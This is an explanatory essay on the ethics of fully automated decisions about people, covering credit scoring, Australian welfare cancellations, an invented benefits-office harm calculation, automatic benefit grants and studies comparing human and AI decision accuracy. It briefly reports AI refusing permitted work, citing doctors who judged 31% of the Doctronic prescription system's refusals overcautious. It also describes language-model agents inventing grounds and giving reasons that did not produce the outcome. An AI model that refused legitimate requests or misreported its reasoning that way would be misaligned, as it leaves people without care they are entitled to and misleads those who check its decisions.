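# The Ethics of Fully Automated Decisions Made Without Human Review

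## What a fully automated decision is and whom it affects

A fully automated decision is a decision about a person that takes effect without anyone considering their case. Lenders, welfare agencies, employers and online platforms make such decisions. Some are trivial, but others can cause someone to lose a home or a job.

An online loan refusal is a standard example of a fully automated decision. The applicant fills in a form with an income, an address, an employer and the sum requested. The lender's software adds information the applicant didn't provide, usually a record of past debts from a credit bureau, a company that collects such records and sells assessments of the people in them. A statistical model combines this information into a score that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, and the software compares the score with a threshold the lender has already set. If the score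 is too low, the applicant sees a refusal on the screen a few minutes after submitting the form. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the same chain of data, score, threshold and outcome. After the refusal, the applicant may be unable to buy a car and therefore to take a job across town, or may borrow from someone who charges much more.

People chose the data, built the model and set the threshold that led to this refusal, but none of them knew of the applicant. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), does not count this design work as human involvement. The data protection regulator reasons that the work comes too early to change any specific outcome.

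It can also be hard to say at which link in the chain the decision happens. If a lender nearly always follows the bureau's score, the bureau has in effect already made the decision. Rijo recounts that the EU's Court of Justice accepted this in a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, ruling that a score can itself be the automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

### What counts as human review

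The loan refusal lacked human review. In human review, a person with the time, information and authority to change the outcome examines the case before the decision takes effect. Most disputes about whether a decision is fully automated are about whether one of those conditions was met.

A decision is not fully automated if a person really weighs the machine's advice before making it. A bank employee may see a low credit score, look at the rest of the file, and lend anyway. The ICO gives a workplace example: a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning. If the system sent the warning letter automatically, the decision would be fully automated, even though the software that counts late arrivals would be the same. To tell which sort of decision an organisation is making, one therefore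 has to look at what people do with the output, not only at the software.

Token review, in which a person approves a decision without in practice weighing the case, makes that harder than it sounds. On paper it looks just like the HR manager's decision, with a name, a click and a time of approval. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives several reasons for it. Reviewers may lack the time, context or skills to do anything except "rubber stamp" what the computer has prepared. They may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Some may follow the recommendation to avoid blame, because they can point to the computer if it is wrong but would have to explain a mistaken override themselves.

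A decision with only a token review is still fully automated, since nobody weighed the case. European data protection authorities took this view in 2017, and the ICO takes it now. Its draft guidance requires that in every case the reviewer understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data and have the discretion to alter the result. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part. Such records help, but they will not always show whether the review was more than a token one. If a reviewer agrees with the software 99 times in 100, the reviewer may be approving its results without weighing the cases, or the software may be right that often.

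A decision is also fully automated if a person reviews it only after someone challenges it. The ICO describes a retail bank whose system profiles customers' spending and repayments and immediately decides whether to offer a higher credit limit. Nobody looks at the individual case unless the customer challenges the outcome. Complaints procedures can do a great deal of good. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), online platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years. But people have to live with the first decision until it is reversed, and those who never complain get no review.

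A decision can be fully automated even when people take part in the process around it. If staff check one case in fifty, the other forty-nine are decided without review, which is why the ICO does not count spot checks as meaningful human involvement. A clerk who only enters the data does not review the decision either.

The ICO's definition of an automated decision is narrower in one respect. Where a business has set a simple rule in advance, such as which payment cards it accepts, the ICO treats the person who set the rule as the one who decided. That may be sensible for payment cards, but it fits less well when the rule stops someone's income, because the person affected, like the loan applicant, has received an outcome without anyone looking at their case. For ethical purposes, a fixed rule can produce a fully automated decision.

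### Three ways to produce a decision, and how each goes wrong

Fixed rules are the oldest method of automating decisions. Programmers write down conditions, the software checks whether a case meets them, and the result determines the outcome. Errors typically occur when the software correctly applies a wrong rule.

A recent Australian case shows how this can happen without any malfunction. Job seekers there receive income support on conditions such as searching for work and attending appointments. Missed obligations earn demerits, demerits lead to penalties, and the third penalty is cancellation, after which the person must wait four weeks and apply again. Until April 2022, the law required the authorities to reduce or cancel payment once they were satisfied that someone had persistently failed to meet these obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then made this discretionary,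 so an official had to consider the person's circumstances before cancelling, but nobody changed the computer system to match. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 964 people lost their income support through automatic cancellations before the responsible department ordered a stop in July 2024, and another 45 lost it afterwards. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the national government, found the cancellations unlawful.

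The case is also close to the boundary of the definition. The official process included a public servant's check on whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse, so a person may well have looked at part of the file. But no one weighed whether to cancel, and that was the decision that took the money away.

A second weakness of rules, even up-to-date ones, is that they need sharp categories. Zuiderveen Borgesius relays an observation about the "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that applied rules taken from specialists: a person is not simply old or not old, but ages gradually. A rule that demands three monthly payslips works for most employees but fails for someone who worked irregular shifts for four employers, even if that person's income clearly qualifies.

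A predicted score with a threshold, as in the loan example, handles differences of degree better. The software estimates something about the person from patterns in past data, and the organisation picks a cut-off. The examples in the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) include a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by predicted urgency and a car insurer that sets premiums based on whether people's social media posts suggest they drive safely.

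Decisions based on a score are least reliable near the threshold. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is below 90%, and the estimate for any one person can easily be off by three percentage points. Then anyone with a score between 87% and 93% could belong on either side of the threshold. The estimates are too imprecise to distinguish an applicant at 89.8% from one at 90.1%, but only the second gets the loan. Raising the threshold produces more wrongful refusals (of people who qualify), and lowering it produces more wrongful grants (to people who do not). Unless the score separates the two groups perfectly, the lender has to accept some errors, and the choice of threshold determines how many there are of each kind.

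Fully automated decisions can also be badly wrong for unusual people. The ICO warns that what is true of much of a population may not be true of an individual in it. Someone who has just moved to the country, or who has always paid in cash, has few records of the kind the model learned from, so the score reflects people who resemble the applicant only superficially. That score may be far from the threshold and so not look doubtful.

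A model can learn old prejudices too. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a program that a British medical school built in the 1980s to sort applications, trained on the school's own earlier admission files. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done so. The choice of what to predict can have a similar effect. If an employer defines a good worker as one who is rarely late, and poorer people live further from the office, the score will count against them however well they do the job.

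The newest method is the language-model agent, a program built around a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) with permission to take actions such as opening records and entering an outcome. In a benefits case, an agent could read the doctor's letter, the bank statements and the claimant's own account, write an assessment, and record a refusal. Its advantage over a rule-based system is that it can consider information nobody foresaw and created a field for, such as a letter explaining that a missed appointment fell on the day of a funeral.

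A language model agent makes different kinds of errors. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, and small changes in the wording or order of the documents can change the result, so two people with equivalent files may get different outcomes. The agent may also invent grounds, such as a payslip that is not in the file or a condition that is not in the law, and these read as fluently as true ones. Even when every stated ground is accurate, the written reasons may not be what produced the outcome. An auditor can read a rule and recompute a score, but checking an agent's assessment means going back to the file, which is much of the work the agent was meant to save. Published measurements seem to be scarce, so it is hard to say how often these errors occur in live decisions about people.

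Real systems often mix the methods. An agent might extract an income figure from a scanned payslip, a model might score the case, and a rule might then stop the payment. If the agent misread a digit, the result would look like an ordinary refusal.

### Where such decisions happen in 2026

The largest official count comes from online platforms. EU law requires them to report each decision to remove or restrict content, and the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held about 3.8 billion reports for the six months to early September 2026. Platforms labelled 43% of the decisions fully automated, or roughly nine million a day. According to an independent re-aggregation of the data, *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*, product listings taken down by shopping sites dominate the volume. Losing a listing may matter a good deal to a small seller, but it is much less serious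 than losing a benefit.

Figures for weightier decisions are smaller and less reliable. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a 2024 government survey in which 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of those with 250 or more employees, reported making fully automated decisions. The ICO notes that many firms describe their systems as "decision support" because a person remains involved. That is probably true of many of them, but a firm whose staff approve every output without checking it would give the same description, so the survey may well undercount. In the public sector, the ICO lists welfare eligibility checks and fraud detection among the uses, and more than 100 algorithmic tools had appeared on the central government's register by November 2025. A tool qualifies if it significantly influences decisions, so many of those listed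 may only inform decisions that people make.

AI agents mostly do not yet act alone, at least in British finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). About 100 firms completed the survey, reporting on their own practices. Of these, 80% used AI agents and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times.

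Fully automated decisions can also affect people's work. Between 2018 and 2022, the ride-hailing company Uber automatically suspended drivers' accounts when its systems flagged possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and it closed accounts permanently if ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were suspended. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has ended the practice and appealed against the fine. In Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, objects that drivers got no warning and that a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

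### Clients, staff and the public

Three groups have a stake in how such systems work. Clients, in a broad sense, are the people the decisions are about, such as loan applicants, job seekers and Uber drivers. Staff run the service or work alongside the system. They answer the phone when a payment stops, and they may have to defend a decision they did not make and cannot explain. The public bears the costs and effects without being a party to the decision. It includes taxpayers and other borrowers, who pay for defaults through higher interest. The public's stake can be large. According to the ICO, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions expects its fraud-detection algorithms for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to save £1.6 billion by 2030–31.

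These groups' interests can conflict, as they did in Australia between March and July 2024. By March the employment department had draft advice that the automatic cancellations might be against the law. Job seekers needed the cancellations to stop at once. The basic payment for a job seeker with a partner was about 715 Australian dollars a fortnight, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that people on the payment already lived below the poverty line. Stopping the automation meant more work for staff, because an official would have to consider the person's circumstances before each lawful cancellation. The public pays for the benefit and wants people to meet the conditions, but it also has reason to want a government that obeys its own laws. The department let the cancellations run until July. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* quotes the Ombudsman's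 judgment that the department chose to pass the risk "to job seekers rather than assuming the risk for itself".

The department belonged to none of the three groups, but its managers decided whose interests to override. Managers in that position can turn to two ethical frameworks for guidance. Beneficence is the principle that one should do good for others and weigh benefits against harms. Here, that would have meant weighing the savings from automation against the harm a wrongly cancelled payment does to someone with no other income. Value-sensitive design is a method in which designers identify the values of everyone affected and turn them into requirements for the system, such as a rule that no payment stops until an official has recorded a reason.

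## When removing human review does more good than harm

Beneficence was a working principle in medicine before anyone applied it to software. *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979, made it one of four principles, alongside non-maleficence, respect for autonomy and justice. The book divides beneficence into two separate duties. One is to do good, which includes preventing and removing harm, and the other is to balance benefits against harms.

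The duty to balance resembles utilitarianism but has a smaller role. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, Beauchamp explains that John Stuart Mill's supreme test of a right action was whether it produced the greatest balance of happiness over unhappiness, summed across everyone affected. In the four-principle scheme, balancing is one duty among several and another principle can override it, so a system that produces the best total may still be wrong.

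The principle of non-maleficence prohibits causing harm. Beauchamp explains that people must follow its prohibitions impartially, whereas rules of beneficence require positive action and leave more room to choose whom to help. For example, a donor may support one charity and ignore another, but may not steal from either. The philosopher Bernard Gert argued that only the prohibitions are general moral obligations and that helping is an ideal, though he accepted that particular roles carry duties to help. A benefits agency has such a role, so on either view it ought to pay the people who qualify.

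Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, applied the scheme to AI. They compared six prominent statements of AI ethics, containing 47 principles in total, and found that the four principles from bioethics covered much of their content. They added a fifth, explicability, which requires that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it. Beneficence was perhaps the easiest of the four to find, in phrases such as "well-being" and "common good". These phrases are so broad that a lender or a welfare agency could apply them to almost any system. Floridi and Cowls also argue that people must understand what good or harm a system is doing before they can call it beneficent. An agency that has never measured how many eligible people its software refuses can't know how much harm the software is doing.

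### A test for removing the reviewer

Medical research offers a model for a more definite approach. The Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1978, set the ethical framework for American research on human subjects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the commission wanted ethics committees to see data on a study's benefits and risks, and on other ways of obtaining the same benefits. An organisation that wants to remove human review can do something similar in four steps.

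The first step in judging whether removing human review does more good than harm is to name who benefits. "Efficiency" could mean that clients get decisions sooner, that staff have less repetitive work or that taxpayers pay less, and a change that helps one of these groups may harm another.

The second step is to compare the software with the human process that is actually available. If officials have six minutes for each file, the agency should measure how accurate they are in six minutes, rather than compare the software with a careful official who has an hour. But an agency can also make its human process look bad by understaffing it, so the comparison should include what officials could do with the money that the software would cost.

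Third, the organisation should count delay as a harm. Someone waiting for a benefit may fall behind on the rent or borrow at high interest, and a correct decision that arrives after an eviction has lost much of its value. Delay is easy to overlook because error rates do not measure it.

The last step is to check who gains and who loses, since the overall outcome can improve while a small group becomes much worse off.

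### The invented benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office illustrates the test. It receives 100,000 applications a year, 70,000 of them from eligible people. Staff take a month to decide. They wrongly refuse 4% of eligible applicants and wrongly approve 5% of ineligible ones. The office is considering software that would decide immediately, wrongly refusing 3% of eligible applicants and wrongly approving 6% of ineligible ones.

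To add up different kinds of harm, the office has to give each a weight. It counts a month's delay to an eligible person as 1, a wrongful refusal as 20 and a wrongful grant as 2.

| Invented office, one year | Staff | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 2,800 | 2,100 |
| Wrongful grants | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Eligible people who wait a month | 70,000 | 0 |
| Harm from refusals (× 20) | 56,000 | 42,000 |
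| Harm from grants (× 2) | 3,000 | 3,600 |
| Harm from delay (× 1) | 70,000 | 0 |
| **Total harm** | **129,000** | **45,600** |

The software does much less harm in total, mostly because it is faster. Delay accounts for 70,000 points of the 83,400-point difference. If the office hired enough staff to decide in a week (roughly a quarter of a month), the staff total would fall to 76,500. Even if staff decided at once, they would do more harm, 59,000 points to the software's 45,600, because they wrongly refuse more people.

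The weights are value judgments. No data can establish that a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful grant, and an office that wanted a particular answer could look for weights that produce it. But leaving the weights out doesn't avoid the judgment, because simply adding up the errors gives both kinds the same weight and gives delay none. An office does better to publish its weights and work out how far they would have to move before the answer changed.

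In this example, the weights would have to change a lot to alter the result. The software is worse than staff only in making 300 more wrongful grants, so the totals would be equal only if each wrongful grant counted 280, as much as 14 wrongful refusals. Results for other systems would be more sensitive to the weights. Software that wrongly refused 5% of eligible people would do more harm than staff if each wrongful refusal counted more than about 99. That weight is not unreasonable for someone who becomes homeless after a refusal.

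Surveys can help choose the weights. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people in the US and the UK whether a public servant or an AI program should handle a benefit application. They varied how many weeks the program saved and how many more eligible people it wrongly rejected. On average, American respondents would accept a 2.4-percentage-point increase in wrongful rejections to save one week. In the UK, where the questions concerned Universal Credit, the figure was 5 points.

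If 100 eligible people each save a week and 2.4 more of them are wrongly refused, these answers imply that each wrongful refusal counts as much as about 42 weeks of waiting, or nearly ten months. The British answers imply 20 weeks, a little under five months. The invented office counts each wrongful refusal as 20 months, which protects wrongly refused people more than either average would.

But averages can hide the views of the people who depend on the benefit. In a third study, of equal numbers of American claimants and non-claimants, Dong and colleagues found that claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, while both groups gave accuracy almost the same weight. Halving the weight of delay in the invented office would lower the staff total to 94,000, still about twice the software's. All these were hypothetical choices in online surveys, and someone with an overdue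 rent bill might choose differently, but they are better evidence than an official's guess.

### When most errors fall on one group

Suppose that 1,400 of the software's 2,100 wrongful refusals at the invented office fall on 5,000 eligible people with irregular incomes, such as seasonal workers or people with several part-time jobs, and that staff errors fall evenly. For these 5,000 people, the rate of wrongful refusal rises from 4% to 28%. For the other 65,000 eligible people, it falls from 4% to about 1%. The total harm is still 45,600 because the software still wrongly refuses 2,100 people.

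Even in the irregular-income group, 3,600 people get the right answer a month sooner. But the group as a whole is worse off by the office's own weights. Staff would cause it 9,000 points of harm (200 wrongful refusals and 5,000 months of waiting), and the software causes 28,000. The software wrongly refuses 1,200 more people than staff would, and saves 5,000 people a month's wait. This harms the group overall if a refusal is worse than about four months' delay, and the averages from the first two surveys are both higher than that.

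The office could give extra weight to harm that falls on this group, but it would have to count that harm more than five times as heavily as harm to anyone else before the total turned against the software. The gains to the other 65,000 people outweigh almost anything that happens to the 5,000. The total can show that automation does more good than harm overall, but it doesn't give a seasonal worker a reason for being refused money that staff would probably have paid.

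That complaint matters under non-maleficence, because other people's gains do not cancel a harm the office causes. The principle is more workable if it forbids only harm that the office can foresee and could avoid with reasonable effort. If it forbade every wrongful refusal, it would rule out both processes, since staff wrongly refuse 2,800 people. The office may have been careless before anyone broke down the figures, but once it knows about the 28%, it is choosing to continue the same refusals each month, much as the Australian department chose to let its automatic cancellations continue after a legal warning.

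The principle seems to apply more strongly when software stops a payment than when it refuses a new one, because someone who loses an existing payment has probably planned rent and food around it. The difference is one of degree, since an eligible applicant who is refused also loses money that the law provides. Still, it is a reason to require stronger evidence before automating cancellations than refusals.

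Justice also requires comparing how the system treats different people. Here, eligible people with irregular incomes are about 26 times as likely as other eligible people to be wrongly refused, perhaps because the designers had monthly payslips in mind. These applicants have done nothing to deserve the extra risk, and many of them are likely to have less to fall back on. Some theories make that last point central. Madison Powers and Ruth Faden, for example, begin their account of global justice with the well-being of the worst off, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Equal error rates are not enough by themselves, because the office could achieve them by wrongly refusing 28% of all eligible people, which would help nobody.

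So beneficence alone does not justify using this software for every applicant, although it gives a strong reason to use it for most of them. If the office can recognise irregular incomes from the application form, sending those cases to staff would reduce the total harm by a further 19,000 points, and all three principles would support the change. The choice is harder if the office can't identify these applicants in advance. Returning every case to staff would then prevent 1,200 wrongful refusals but cause 1,900 others, and it would make everyone wait. Automation then seems defensible if people can get a wrongful refusal corrected quickly, though someone who gives strict priority to the worst off could reasonably disagree.

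### Benefits granted without an application

The calculation so far includes only people who apply, but many eligible people never do. According to Eurofound's *Ensuring citizens receive social benefits*, this is usually because they don't know about the benefit, find the process too complicated, feel ashamed or distrust the institution. In the US, about 7 million eligible people a year go without food assistance from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), and about 5 million do not claim a tax credit for low-paid workers. Those figures come from *Can We Automate the Safety Net?*, which the law professors Scheffler, Jurow Kleiman and Hammond wrote for Don Moynihan's newsletter.

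If 10,000 eligible people never applied to the invented office, and each suffered a harm of 20 from going without the benefit, the same as for a wrongful refusal, the total harm would be 200,000. That is more than the harm from all the staff's errors and delays combined.

Granting benefits automatically is the strongest case for removing human review. An agency uses records it already has to find people who qualify, and pays them without waiting for an application. People don't have to prove that they qualify, and no official has to judge each case. Agencies often have the records they need. *Multiple Program Participation in the Safety Net* (Cholli and Wu, 2026) found that nearly half of eligible American children not enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, already receive another benefit.

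Helping people to apply does much less. *Take-up and Targeting* reports a randomised experiment with 30,000 elderly Americans who were probably eligible for SNAP but not enrolled. Over nine months, 6% of those who received no help enrolled, compared with 11% of those who were sent a notice that they were likely to qualify. Among those who were also offered help with the application, 18% enrolled, leaving more than four in five without the benefit.

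By contrast, Scheffler and colleagues report take-up of nearly 100% for Social Security and for Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' bills for older people. Both automatically enrol nearly everyone eligible. When Massachusetts suspended automatic enrolment in health insurance, new enrolments fell by 33%. In Portugal, poorer families used to have to request a discount on their energy bills and supply documents. The government made the discount automatic in 2016, using tax and social security records, and the number of families receiving it rose by roughly 400%, according to *ASET*, a description of the scheme from the European Institute of Public Administration. That figure measures growth in recipients, so it doesn't show how many eligible families still miss out.

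France has issued energy vouchers both automatically and on request. Its regular voucher is posted each year to low-income households, which don't have to apply. *Rapport d'information sur l'évaluation du chèque énergie* (Amblard and Rolland, 2026), by two members of the National Assembly, gives its take-up as 84.5% in 2023. During the energy crisis, France also offered vouchers for heating oil and firewood that people had to request online, with an invoice as proof, and only about 20% of eligible households did so. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of automation. The special vouchers were open to better-off households, which needed them less. The 84.5% also matches the share of the regular vouchers' value that households spent, so it leaves out eligible households that never received one.

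Automatic payments also have to continue without a claim, because their advantage is that people don't have to apply. In a British trial, the government temporarily paid Pension Credit, a top-up for older people on low incomes, to some people who had not claimed it, and stopped if they still didn't claim. The temporary payments were less effective than home visits at getting people to apply. *Automating Benefits*, by Benefits in the Future, reports that about five months after the trial, 8.6% of the people who had received the payments had made a successful claim, compared with 13.1% of those who had received a home visit instead and 2.9% of those who had received neither.

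Errors in an automatic grant are also usually less harmful to clients. If the agency pays someone who does not qualify, the public loses some money, and the recipient may be no worse off unless the agency later demands the money back. But automatic systems can also leave out people who qualify, as happened recently in France on a very large scale.

French officials had used housing tax records to work out who lived together, since the voucher depends on the whole household's income. After France abolished the tax on main homes, the tax authority stopped collecting that information. For 2025, officials instead matched income tax records with electricity meters. According to Amblard and Rolland, the match missed 1.8 million households, although the new criteria should not have excluded any previous recipient. The number of automatic vouchers fell from 5.5 million to 3.8 million. An online portal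 for people whom the match had missed had produced only about 380,000 vouchers by the end of April 2026.

Those households received no refusal notice. The voucher just didn't come, and many people may not have realised they were entitled to one. Officials had rejected the simpler option of using income tax records alone because it would have cost another €870 million, partly from paying people who lived with someone better off. The stricter match avoided those payments but wrongly excluded a great many households. An agency that grants benefits automatically should therefore still let people apply, and check each year whether the number of recipients has dropped for no good reason.

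### Savings and consent

By the end of April 2026, France had paid out about €200 million less for the 2025 vouchers than for the previous year's. Amblard and Rolland write that this money was "saved" (their quotation marks) at the expense of the poorest.

Counting an institution's savings as a benefit to clients is misleading, because an agency can save money by wrongly refusing people as well as by deciding faster. The first step of the test therefore requires separate accounts for clients, staff and the public. The invented office's total includes no savings, so its result can't come from cheaper administration. Savings still matter to taxpayers, and the office might use the money to give difficult cases more attention. But until it does, the gain belongs to the public, and the office should not cite the savings as evidence that the system is for clients' benefit.

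A further objection is that doing good to people without asking them is paternalism. In Beauchamp's definition, paternalism means intentionally overriding a person's known preferences in order to benefit that person or prevent harm to them. By that definition, automating decisions isn't always paternalistic. An applicant who wants money quickly and has no view about who decides has no preference for the office to override. It becomes paternalism when an applicant asks for a human decision and the office says no because it thinks software is better for them. (If it says no because staff are expensive, that is a different matter, and the office should say so.)

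Almost nobody defends paternalism unless it meets at least four conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The person must be at risk of a substantial, preventable harm or loss, the action must be likely to prevent it, the action's benefits must outweigh its risks, and no less restrictive alternative may achieve the same end. For most applicants to the invented office, the software might meet the first three. For those with irregular incomes, it fails the third because it exposes them to more harm than it prevents. It also fails the fourth for everyone if the office could let applicants choose between an immediate decision by software and a decision by staff in a month.

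The evidence suggests that officials should ask applicants what they would choose rather than assume they know. In the first two surveys by Dong and colleagues, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, whatever the combination of speed and errors, by an average of about six points on a 100-point scale. Non-claimants who tried to predict claimants' answers overestimated that willingness, and in the UK they did so even when accurate predictions earned them money. Having claimed benefits in the past or knowing a claimant did not detectably improve their guesses. In *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham consider whether the people subject to a system could reasonably endorse it. Most applicants might well endorse the invented office's software, but a seasonal worker who knew about the 28% would have good reason not to.

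Automatic grants also help people who have not asked for help. Cholli and Wu note that some households may go without a benefit because they place little value on it, while others want it but give up on the paperwork. Nobody can tell from low take-up alone which reason applies to a particular household. But automatic grants are usually easy to refuse. A French household can leave its voucher unspent, and an agency can let people opt out permanently. The small effort of declining an unwanted benefit is a much lighter burden than applying is for someone who needs the money. This defence of automatic grants is weaker if enrolment costs people money, as it can with health insurance.

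People may also object to what the agency does with their records. Some of the specialists whom Scheffler and colleagues interviewed feared that US immigration authorities could use data that agencies had shared to enrol people in benefits. An immigrant family that qualifies for help might therefore have good reason to prefer that no agency looked for it. One specialist proposed that agencies share only a flag showing that a person is eligible, and keep the income and household details to themselves. This would reduce the risk, but even a flag can reveal that someone is poor, and the family would still have to trust the agency that holds the details.

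## How accurate people, machines and the two together are

The invented benefits office could compare staff with software because the example gave an error rate for each. A real organisation has to measure those rates, as well as how well a person does when reviewing the software's proposals, because it gives up that review when it removes the reviewer.

Recent experiments mostly cast doubt on the common assumption that a person and a machine together must be more accurate than either alone, since each can catch the other's mistakes. Whether machines are more accurate than people depends heavily on the task and the tool. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi call the assumption about combining the two the "Better Together Argument". They also discuss the "Awful Human Argument", which holds that people decide so badly that machines can do better, and they think both arguments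 are too optimistic.

### Language models deciding court cases

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave a language model a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal was by a military officer convicted of aiding war crimes. Different versions of the file contained a precedent that pointed towards either upholding or reversing the conviction, and described the officer as either remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court. The officer's attitude had no legal relevance.

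The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, followed the precedent and ignored the officer's character. The judges, on average, gave the precedent less weight and were more likely to rule for the sympathetic officer. Law students in an earlier, similar experiment behaved more like the model than like the judges. Posner and Saran tried many other models and got largely the same result.

Whether the model was more accurate depends on what judges are for. If the right outcome is the one the precedent requires, the model did better. If good judges sometimes soften the law when it leads to a bad result, it may have done worse, and Posner and Saran leave that open. For a benefit with fixed conditions the first view seems easier to defend, because an official isn't supposed to pay likeable applicants more readily. But this was a single case, and the main decision was simply whether to uphold or reverse. Posner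 later ran an experiment on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. There the judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

Writing a full judgment was much harder for the models of 2025. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1 reached up to 88.4% accuracy when it could look up legal sources, but its written ruling, the best of the group, scored 37 out of 100. The judges who marked the rulings found basic errors of legal logic. Today's models are much stronger, so the scores are probably out of date. Still, an agency that tests a model only on outcomes could miss a weakness in the reasons the model gives people for refusing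 them.

### Medical systems that act without a clinician

Some medical software already works without a clinician interpreting the result. One system, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In its main trial, with 900 patients in primary-care offices, it flagged 87.2% of those who had the disease and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. It therefore missed about one in eight patients with the disease, but those figures do not show how many a specialist would have missed. Many patients would otherwise get no examination, so a system less accurate than a specialist could still find more disease by reaching more people. In a later trial, autonomous screening raised the exam completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100%.

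A pilot program in Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions. Since January 2026, residents have been able to use a service called Doctronic to renew any of about 190 medicines for $4. For each group of medicines, the company's doctors check the first 250 renewals before the pharmacy receives them and another 1,000 afterward. The system is then meant to work alone, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

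At launch, Doctronic claimed that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time (Fortune, 2026). But in the first five months of the pilot, doctors agreed with 91% of the prescription renewals the system recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The share rises to 97% if approval by either of two doctors is enough. Doctors considered 31% of the system's refusals to renew overcautious.

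These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, and the reviewers worked for the company. They may also have agreed too readily with a recommendation they had already seen. By the end of September the system had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, and in 13 of the reviewed renewals both doctors disagreed with it on safety grounds. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, but a doctor was still authorising every prescription. This is reassuring about supervised use, but it doesn't yet show what happens without supervision.

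The published results also don't compare the system with ordinary renewals, which may be less careful than people imagine. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes clinicians working through queues of refill requests with limited review of recent blood tests or changes in the patient's condition. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that eleven members of the state's medical licensing board nevertheless called for a halt, citing side effects and drug interactions. A hurried doctor can at least open the patient's file, whereas researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic found no public evidence that the system sees laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some of the listed medicines require blood tests to be used safely.

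### The refused borrower who would have repaid

Decisions based on predictions are harder to check. A lender finds out whether the people it approved repay their loans, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of those borrowers default. It made 60 wrongful grants, but its wrongful refusals could number anywhere from 0 to 400.

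Past decisions determine which cases get a label such as "repaid" or "defaulted", which statisticians call the selective labels problem. A lender that tests new software on its 600 old loans tests it only on people its loan officers already considered safe.

Gates, Perry and Zorn, who worked for the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, found in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (2002) that the company's software predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters and would have approved more borrowers. They used loans that lenders had already made, so we can learn little from the result about the people lenders had refused.

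In bail cases, a judge who jails a defendant never learns whether that person would have fled or committed a crime if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly got round this by comparing judges in New York City. Some are more lenient than others, though they receive similar cases. The researchers simulated having a model pick additional people to jail from among the defendants lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record. They compared the results with those of stricter judges and estimated that the model could reduce crime by released defendants by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42% fewer people without increasing crime.

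A randomised trial needs fewer assumptions. Suppose the lender randomly assigns 2,000 applicants to two equal groups. Loan officers decide every application, but they see a credit score for only one group. Nobody knows how many people in each group would repay a loan, but random assignment makes that number, *N*, about the same in both.

| Of 1,000 applicants | Officers alone | Officers with score |
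|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 600 |
| Approved and defaulted | 60 | 45 |
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 555 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | *N* − 540 | *N* − 555 |

The score prevents 15 wrongful grants and 15 wrongful refusals, whatever *N* is. The lender learns less from the trial about how accurate the score would be if it decided alone. If the score would approve 50 people whom the officers refused, it could be right about all of them or none, so the lender can only estimate a range for its accuracy.

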